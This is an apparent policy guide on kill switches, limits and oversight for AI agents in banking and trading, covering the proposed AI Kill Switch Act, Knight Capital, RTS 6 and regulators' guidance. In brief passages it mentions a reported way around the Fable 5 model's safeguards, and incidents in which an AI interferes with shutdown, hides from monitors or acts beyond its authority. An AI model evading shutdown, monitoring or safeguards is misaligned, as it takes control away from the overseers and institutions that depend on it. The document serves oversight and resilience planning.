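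The order also took a tool from people who defend computer systems. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that roughly 100 security leaders demanded that the order be reversed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, and that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The fact that other models could find them weakens the case for the order, but it also means defenders had substitutes for that task.

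### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government had to use export law against Fable 5 because it had no power designed for shutting down an AI model. H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create one. The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
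- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

The department would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. In writing them, it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as graduated measures: slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending the whole system, shutting it down, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill only requires the department to consider these measures, so the final rules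 might not make a backup mandatory.

The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident". A covered incident is interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Companies would have 15 days to report one. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

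*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to both the Fable 5 shutdown and the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill doesn't fit either case well. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The Fable 5 order followed a report that people could get around the model's safeguards, which isn't on the bill's list of incidents unless the department interprets "loss of control" broadly enough to include it.

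In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### What the bill would mean for a bank or hospital

Few banks or hospitals earn $500 million from an AI system that they offer to others, so the duties would fall mainly on their AI providers. An order would still affect the banks and hospitals that use the system. The provider would have to tell users about the order "to the extent practicable", but the bill sets no minimum notice.

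Only the provider could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time. The provider could also go to court. A bank that depends on such a model should plan for at least a week without it. A week's outage would add 39,200 alerts to the backlog if the 40 analysts were the bank's only fallback. Planning for a longer outage would be wiser, because the bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them.

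TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that companies would need a redundant system that could switch to another model immediately. This is good advice whether or not the bill passes, and EU operational resilience law already requires banks to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers. A hospital can also ask for a contract that requires its provider to keep an earlier version of the model available. Where an order allows it, the contract could require the provider to disable the dangerous capability before suspending the whole model. For example, a prescription agent could keep working without the model's hacking skills.

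### Conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart grows with the backlog, so the bank should set its conditions before any incident:

1. Staff know the cause and have fixed it, or have disabled the tool through which it did harm.
2. Every unfinished item has a recorded outcome. Otherwise the agent may repeat refunds that clerks have already paid by hand.
3. The corrected agent handles the requests from the incident properly, and still handles ordinary ones.
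4. The gate, its limits and the kill switch work, and the agent has new credentials if an attacker may have had the old ones.
5. The fallback staff stay in place until the agent has worked normally for a set period.
6. A second person, who didn't make the correction, approves the restart.

The agent can return in stages. At first it might only propose refunds for clerks to approve or reject, then pay small refunds itself, and finally resume its normal work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also came back in stages. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovConWire. Fable 5 followed on Anthropic's own services, while customers who used it through other companies' cloud services waited longer.

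A model may also behave differently when it returns. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests now went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A deployer should therefore repeat its own tests before reconnecting, even if the model has the same name.

The backlog can cause another stop. If the refund agent is off for three hours, 3,600 refunds build up. At 25 refunds a minute instead of 20, the agent would clear them in 12 hours, but its average ten-minute total would rise to $21,250. The $25,000 limit would be only about two standard deviations above that average, so ordinary variation would probably trigger the pause before the queue was empty. At 22 a minute, false alarms would be rare, but clearing the queue would take 30 hours. The bank should accept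 the slower pace and have clerks handle the most urgent cases, because raising the limit just after an incident would weaken its protection when the fault is most likely to return.

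## Meeting the rules for automated trading

The law has required automatic limits in share trading for more than a decade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The EU has applied RTS 6, which requires a kill switch as well as automatic limits, since January 2018. Regulators wrote both for conventional trading programs, but AI agents, like those programs, commit money faster than people can check.

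### The US market access rule

An exchange accepts orders only from its members and subscribers, many of which are brokers. Some brokers let customers send orders directly to the exchange under the broker's identifier, and the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers those orders too. If a hedge fund's AI agent trades this way, its orders must pass the broker's checks, even if the fund has its own controls.

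The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), doesn't prescribe a sequence, but a broker could carry out its main checks in this order:

1. **Permission:** The broker blocks orders from people and accounts it hasn't authorised, orders for securities the customer may not trade, and orders that fail any other legal condition for entry.
2. **Price and size:** It rejects orders outside set ranges, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
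3. **Total exposure:** It rejects any order that would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit.
4. **Report:** If the order trades, surveillance staff receive a report immediately.

Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and already has $9.6 million in positions and open orders. An order for 10,000 shares at $50 is normal in price and size, but it would bring the total to $10.1 million, so the broker has to reject it. The broker sets these limits, and the rule requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed".

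The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may use a written contract to pass some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. It can't pass on the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls. A spending limit inside an AI supplier's product would therefore not be enough if the supplier or the customer could change it.

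The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. That certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the market access rule took effect, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

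The fault was in SMARS, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight SMARS servers. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The events of 1 August followed from that:

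| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 | Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. |
| 9:30 | The market opened. The eighth server began sending orders and, without the counter, didn't stop when customers' orders were complete. |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which then started running Power Peg too. |
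| End | From 212 customer orders, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion more than it meant to. |

The loss came to more than $10 million for each minute of trading.

A second technician could have found the missed server, but that check would not have guarded against a different fault in SMARS. The most useful missing control was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 customer orders passed because there was nothing wrong with them. A gate after SMARS could have blocked the excess orders whatever had caused them. The refund agent's gate sits after the agent for the same reason.

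An automatic limit on total exposure would also have helped. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced $2 million limit would have taken effect within about a second. A realistic limit for the whole firm would have been much higher, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped trading after about 80 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $14 million.

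Knight's main risk monitor depended on people watching it. It showed positions without their limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the open, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. On the same assumption, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

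The attempt to go back to the earlier software shows why an earlier version of an AI system needs testing with current requests before it serves as a fallback. The old code was safe only while no orders carried the reused flag.

Knight's compliance department had also concluded that the firm's controls met the rule, after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The department didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in live trading, and it fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

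Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was far larger than the penalty and was already a strong reason to have working limits.

### What RTS 6 adds

RTS 6 specifies in more detail than the US rule how a firm must monitor and stop its trading. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its version is *General organisational requirements*. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the EU's kill-switch article as applying since 3 January 2018, with no known changes.

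Before a firm starts using a trading algorithm, it must set limits on the algorithm's orders, its positions, the number of instruments it trades and the number of venues it uses. Each order must then pass checks on price, value and volume, and the firm must also cap the number of messages it sends to a venue. Orders count towards the limits as soon as the firm sends them, so a burst of orders can't exceed the limits while earlier ones are still waiting to trade.

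RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This control works much like the pause in the bank's refund rule. If placed after SMARS, it could have stopped Power Peg even if no one understood the fault.

A firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is a good model for exceptions to a policy gate, because raising the general limit to let one large order through would weaken the control for every later order.

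While the firm is trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm in real time. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, so even a prompt alert cannot replace limits that block orders automatically.

The kill switch must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues, so the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can operate the switch, or have direct access themselves.

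Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. If Knight had cancelled every open order at the end of the 45 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Using a kill switch can also add to the risk. Suppose a firm has bought $5 million of shares and is about to sell $5 million of futures to protect against a price fall. If the switch cancels the sale, a 4% fall costs the firm $200,000. RTS 6 therefore requires a policy on using the kill switch, a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and a way to shut down without disrupting the market.

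Each year, the risk management function must assess the algorithms and controls and write a report. Internal audit then audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Knight's monitor, which became inaccurate at high volumes, might well have failed this test.

### Recent supervision in Britain and the EU

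Firms still vary in how well they follow these rules. In August 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which examined firms that trade with their own money. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, the review covered ten firms. Most understood their obligations, but the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse.

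Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists more specific weaknesses, including out-of-date documents, inconsistent test records and unclear ownership of trade controls. Unclear ownership is probably the most serious in an emergency, because staff may not know who can change a limit or stop an algorithm. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) says the regulator required two of the firms to attest that they were making progress. The review covered ten firms, which is too few to show how common these problems are across the industry.

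In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors that covers pre-trade controls, testing, outsourcing and, more briefly, AI. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing isn't binding but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any parameter of the order, even when people intervene. Parameters set only for routing an order or processing it after the trade don't count. If a language model proposes a price and a trader clicks "approve", the order is therefore probably algorithmic, and the human approval step doesn't exempt the firm from RTS 6.

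### How exchanges halt trading

A firm's switch controls only its own orders, so exchanges have switches as well. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the companion rules for trading venues, requires a venue to limit how many orders each member sends per second, manage sharp price movements and be able to suspend a member. The venue must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member's own systems can't, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator or the regulator orders a suspension.

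The FCA is consulting on moving provisions from these venue rules into its own handbook. It expects to publish the final policy in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

US exchanges also have a circuit breaker for the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, they halt trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. A separate mechanism pauses trading in a single stock when its price moves too far from its recent average.

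| | Firm's kill switch | Exchange's kill switch | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | The trading firm | The exchange | All the exchanges, under a common rule |
| What triggers it | The firm's decision | A member's request, duplicate orders or a suspension | A large fall in an index |
| What it stops | Any or all of the firm's open orders | One member's open orders on that exchange | Trading by everyone |
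| Main weakness | Depends on the firm noticing its own fault | Leaves the member's orders on other exchanges | Ignores faults that barely move the index |

A market-wide halt would have been little use against Knight's fault. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out, even though 37 individual stocks moved by more than 10%. A halt also gives people time to think but doesn't repair a faulty program, which can carry on if it is still connected when trading resumes.

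### A switch for AI trading across the market

The Bank of England has begun to ask whether AI agents need their own market-wide controls. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She is concerned that, if that changes, agents that respond to the same event in the same way could all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices.

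The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of AI agents in financial markets to find out which design features cause such herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She didn't say what would trigger it or who would operate it. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* puts the speech in the context of pressure from Parliament, where a committee of MPs had criticised the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

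On 30 September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, discussed the broader question of who controls advanced AI models. *Central Banking* headlined its report *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes less specific remarks. Bailey wanted models tested rigorously before and after deployment to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought a formal regulatory framework might follow but was the wrong place to start. He was talking about models that improve themselves, and a kill switch on trading would address only one possible consequence.

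There are good reasons to doubt a market-wide AI switch. Members of the Bank's AI consortium have raised the danger to payments, and a switch could also disrupt trading. The FCA describes algorithmic firms as a major source of liquidity, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell. Suppose buyers are offering to take 10,000 shares within 1% of the current price, and AI agents placed 7,000 of those bids. A sale of 5,000 shares would move the price by less than 1%. If a switch removed the agents, bids for only 3,000 shares would remain, and the same sale would push the price down by more than 1%. The switch would also remove AI sellers, so whether it calmed the market would depend on how much the agents were buying and selling.

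Such a switch would also require a definition of AI trading. ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading includes ordinary programs that have worked for years, so a switch based on it would stop far more than faulty AI. A narrower definition might miss a trader who manually enters whatever orders a language model recommends. RTS 6 already requires firms to know which algorithm produced each order. This is a useful start, but exchanges would need that information in a form that distinguishes AI agents from older software.

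Existing trading halts stop AI agents along with everyone else when prices fall far enough. A separate switch for AI agents would be worth having only if stopping them alone worked better than stopping everyone, or if it could act before prices had moved far. Simulations are a sensible way to test this, but their results will be only as reliable as their assumptions about how firms design their agents. In the meantime, limits at each firm are a better investment because they can catch a fault like Knight's before it affects the market.

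### What FINRA and the SEC expect of AI agents

In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that an AI agent may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority its user intended, and that its many steps may be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human review, how to record its actions and how to restrict what it can do. These suggestions don't create new legal duties.

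The SEC's examination priorities for 2026, also from late 2025, cover whether firms adequately supervise their use of AI, including in trading. For a broker, the market access rule remains the firmer requirement. It applies to orders regardless of what software produced them, so a broker can't excuse a missing limit by saying a language model chose the trade.

### What carries over to language-model agents

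A share order has a fixed format: a stock, a quantity, a price and a direction. The market supplies a current price for comparison, and a firm can add orders together in dollars. Some of an AI agent's actions are nearly as easy to check, but others aren't:

| Control on a share order | Refund | Prescription renewal | Email to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price close to the market price | Amount within the price paid | Dose matches the existing prescription | No comparable reference |
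| Maximum size | $2,000 | Number of days' supply | Length or number of recipients, both poor guides to harm |
| No duplicates | Refunds on the same purchase | Same medicine renewed too early | A reworded copy may look new |
| Limit on the total | $25,000 in ten minutes | Renewals per hour | Emails per hour, though one can leak a secret |
| Cancel open orders | Cancel unsent refunds | Withdraw orders the pharmacy hasn't filled | Cancel unsent emails |

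The refund agent is similar enough to a trading program that its bank can copy most of these controls. They are harder to apply to the prescription agent because the number of renewals is a poor measure of harm to patients. One wrong renewal is more dangerous than 100 correct ones. Numerical limits are weak for emails, so the company has to rely more on restricting what the agent can read, whom it can write to and whether it may write free text.

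The rules about responsibility are easier to apply outside trading than the numerical limits. Any company can require a named person to re-enable a stopped agent, limit each exception to a single action and record who approved each software change. It can also copy the test at twice the previous peak volume. If the refund agent's busiest minute in six months had 30 refunds, the bank would test the gate and the kill switch at 60 a minute.

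RTS 6 requires a firm's test methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", but no practical set of tests can establish this for a language model. The firm should therefore set its order limits on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong.

The firm must also authorise any substantial update to a trading algorithm and remains fully responsible for software it buys. If its AI provider can replace the model without notice, the firm may be trading with an algorithm it has not authorised. It should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and test and authorise the next version before switching.

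Trading firms also trade through an exchange, which has its own limits and can suspend a firm. Most AI agents have no such second barrier. The limits in the bank's payment system serve as one for refunds, and a pharmacy's checks can do so for prescriptions. A company whose agent writes emails would have to build its own, for example by having its mail server refuse messages from the agent to any address outside the customer register.

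## Meeting bank, insurance and payment rules and the EU AI Act

RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have a kill switch, but it doesn't apply to a bank's refund agent or an insurer's pricing model. Other rules do, though not all of them are binding. A firm that breaks a law or regulation can face penalties. Guidance describes what supervisors regard as good practice, and a firm may depart from it but may have to explain why. Consultation drafts and discussion papers carry even less weight, although they contain the most detailed advice on AI agents.

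### The United States

SR 11-7 was US supervisors' main guidance on banks' models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance covers developing, validating, monitoring and governing models, and buying them from suppliers.

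According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance excludes software that follows fixed rules without such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's systems would probably divide like this:

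| System | Within the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Yes | Statistical estimate |
| Fraud score trained on past payments | Yes | Statistical estimate |
| Refund agent | No | Agentic AI |
| Language model used as a guardrail | Probably not | Generative AI |
| Policy gate with fixed rules | No | Rule-based software |

The guidance therefore covers a fraud score that the gate might use, but not the gate or the agent. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also apply to smaller banks with unusually complex models.

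The guidance isn't enforceable, even for models within its scope. The OCC states that non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" won't do so. The extra word matters because a bank with an untested model may also be breaking a binding rule, and an examiner can criticise it for that.

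Several binding rules still apply to a US bank that uses AI agents:

- **Safety and soundness:** A bank needs internal controls suited to its size and the risks it takes. If they fall short, its supervisor can demand a plan to correct them.
- **Information security:** A bank needs a written programme to protect customers' data, with access controls where appropriate.
- **Incidents:** A bank has to notify its main federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer incident. A fault that forces it to switch off an important agent could qualify.
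- **Lending:** A lender has to give a refused applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

None of these rules mentions a policy gate or a kill switch. But a bank that lets an agent pay $102,000 an hour with no limit and no way to stop it would struggle to argue that its internal controls suit the risk.

In its announcement of the guidance, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would "in the near future" request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request will seek comments, not set rules, so banks have no reason to delay their controls until it is complete. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, reported in October that US and European bank regulators were already scrutinising AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption.

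The states regulate US insurers. In December 2023 their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, issued a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since adopted. It states that laws against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, and that each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems. Those laws are binding, while the bulletin explains how regulators expect insurers to comply, mainly through documentation and oversight.

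### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, included generative AI and agents, which the US agencies left out. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects institutions to assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and control the risks of AI from outside suppliers. Institutions can adapt the details to the level of risk in their use of AI.

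Financial institutions in Singapore can also phase in the work. According to Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, the starting date for Sections 3 and 4 is 7 October 2027, and the deadline for Sections 5 and 6 is 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, describes Sections 3 and 4 as covering oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 as covering life-cycle controls and capability.

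This order makes some sense, since a refund limit needs an owner who can set and defend it. But a bank whose agent is already paying refunds shouldn't wait until 2028 to limit them, because a committee and a risk policy wouldn't slow an agent that was losing $17,000 a minute.

MAS guidelines aren't law. Departing from them isn't an offence, but MAS can consider this when assessing an institution's risk. The expectation about suppliers will probably change contracts most. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution is accountable for the AI in its services even if another company developed or runs it. A bank that buys its refund agent therefore needs its own way to limit and stop the agent, or a contractual right to have the supplier do so at once.

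MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. It can draw on *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a detailed proposal it wrote with banks and financial technology companies and published in July 2026. The paper covers what an agent has authority to do, how to assess a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records to keep. Its mechanism is a set of policy gates, which Family Wealth Report describes as checkpoints that verify and record each proposed action first.

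Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that the framework is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* is premature in presenting the paper as a change of direction by the regulator. The framework shows what the industry and its regulator think is feasible. A bank could reasonably use it as a design reference, but shouldn't tell its auditors that MAS requires it.

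### Agents that belong to customers

The refund agent works for the bank, but a customer may also have an AI agent that logs in to the bank and pays bills on the customer's behalf. On 19 November MAS announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol for such cases. According to *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026), the protocol will help a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to permit.

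Many banks have no separate channel for customers' AI agents, so some customers give the agents their passwords. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this because nobody can yet give enough assurance that the agents are safe. If an agent logs in as the customer, the bank's policy gate also can't apply a lower limit to the agent's payments, and its kill switch can't stop the agent without locking out the customer.

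Suppose a customer wants an agent to pay her electricity and water bills, up to $300 a month. If the agent used her password, it could do anything she can do online. With its own identity and a recorded mandate, it could still pay a $120 electricity bill, but the bank's gate would block a $120 transfer to a stranger. The customer could also withdraw the mandate and keep using her account.

EU law already ties some approvals to a particular payment. Under the rules on strong customer authentication, a customer who pays online usually has to prove her identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a phone. The resulting code is valid only for the amount and payee she agreed to. The refund gate's single-use approval for one exact request follows the same principle. An agent with only the customer's password could not complete most of these payments, but one that also controls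 her phone might.

### International and British guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities. Its members published a draft set of 12 practices for AI in June 2026, and the final report was expected in October (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). The practices are options to choose from, and the FSB cannot impose them. Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), which seems likely because those supervisors' own institutions belong to the FSB.

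The draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is unusually specific about agents. For agents that handle money, it suggests:

- human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a set value
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment
- a record of every transaction

Other suggestions are to give each agent its own identifier, limit agents and their sub-agents to the permissions their tasks need, and watch for agents that read more customer records than they need.

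The bank couldn't adopt the second suggestion for every refund. If clerks spent four minutes on each of 1,200 refunds an hour, 80 of them would have to work at once, and the agent would save the bank little. The bank can get much of the same protection by giving the payment key to the gate and sending only the larger refunds to a clerk. The suggestion makes more sense for an agent that makes a few large payments a day.

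The FSB treats a kill switch as a form of human oversight. The draft's definition covers everything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the AI system to people, so a bank that can disable only the refund tool would satisfy it. The FSB also wants institutions to have fallbacks for their most important AI services, such as a second provider or staff who can do the work by hand.

It also recommends checking the people who approve actions. Suppose 2% of the refunds held for a clerk are improper. A clerk who caught every improper refund would have less than a 2% chance of approving 200 in a row (0.98^200 = 0.018). A manager who sees such a run should find out whether the clerk is reading the requests or whether the gate is holding the wrong refunds.

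In one example in the draft, a financial institution bars a new agent from all financial transactions until after more tests, and reviews a sample of its other work. This is a sensible way to start, but sampling would be a poor control once the agent could pay refunds. If staff reviewed 1% of refunds, there would be only a 19% chance that they reviewed any of the 21 fraudulent refunds that the gate allowed in the earlier example.

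The draft also accepts that a model card may describe how a developer built a model and what it can do, but not how a bank can connect the model safely to its own systems. If a supplier won't provide enough information, the FSB suggests extra testing, closer supervision, stricter approvals or restricting the system to low-risk work. If none of these is enough, the institution may have to do without the system.

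In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations on models in a supervisory statement called SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It has five principles:

1. Identify models and classify them by risk.
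2. Give a senior manager overall responsibility.
3. Develop, test and use models with care.
4. Have independent staff validate them.
5. Reduce the remaining risk, for instance by restricting how staff may use a weak model.

SS1/23 is guidance, like SR 26-2, but its definition of a model is broader and includes models with qualitative output. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying parts of the statement to important rule-based methods, so a British bank can't assume that a language model, or even a complicated gate, falls outside it. The PRA asks mostly for an inventory, tests and validation reports. The statement's closest equivalent to a runtime limit is a restriction on a model's use, which a gate could enforce.

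Britain's binding operational resilience rules require banks and large insurers to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the longest disruption they can accept before customers or the financial system suffer intolerable harm. Since March 2025, these firms have had to be able to stay within those tolerances. If a bank sets a 24-hour tolerance for a service that depends on AI, its fallback has to be working within 24 hours of the AI being stopped, even if the provider never restores the model.

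### DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information technology in general, so it applies to AI agents as it does to other software.

DORA requires firms to maintain a written framework for managing technology risk and a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. They must limit access to systems and data to what people and programs legitimately need, and detect unusual activity using thresholds that trigger alerts. They must also design their network connections so that they can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to keep a problem from spreading.

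The last requirement comes from cybersecurity, but the bank could use the same connection as part of its kill switch. It would still have to deal separately with refunds already in the payment system's queue.

For critical or important functions, a firm also needs a plan for continuing without a supplier and must test its continuity plans at least once a year. A bank that relied on Claude Fable 5 for such a function in June 2026 should therefore have had a tested way to work without it. The European supervisors can also directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the main cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

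A firm has to notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Losses above €100,000 are one of several criteria for a major incident. The refund agent running at ten times its normal rate would pass that amount in under ten minutes, so the bank should expect to assess whether to report the fault while it is still investigating it. A decision log that shows the number, value and times of the refunds would help with both.

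### Payment deadlines during a stop

Payment law also limits how long the bank can hold complaints after it stops the refund agent. If an EU customer reports an unauthorised payment, her bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank may delay if it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities in writing. A US bank generally has ten business days to investigate a disputed electronic payment from a current account, or longer if it credits the customer in the meantime.

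These deadlines generally don't apply to a complaint about a parcel that never arrived, so the bank needs to know which complaints they do cover before it stops the agent. It can hold an ordinary complaint for a day before passing it to staff, but the same delay would leave an EU bank very little time to refund an unauthorised payment.

If 5% of the 28,800 complaints the agent handles each day concern unauthorised payments, that is 1,440 a day. At four minutes each, they would take 96 hours of work, or 12 clerks working eight hours. The other 95% would need 228 clerks. An EU bank with 12 trained clerks could therefore meet its legal deadline while the agent is stopped, provided that it can pick out the urgent complaints without the agent's help, which a tick box on the complaint form would allow.

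### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" uses. Annex III of the Act lists some of these. An AI system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product (such as a medical device) that an outside body must assess before sale.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
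| Scoring a company's creditworthiness | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the entry on credit exempts it |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Setting prices for car or home insurance | No |
| Deciding for a public authority who may receive healthcare or benefits | Yes |
| Ranking emergency calls or emergency patients | Yes |
| Diagnosing or guiding treatment as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes |
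| Paying refunds | No |

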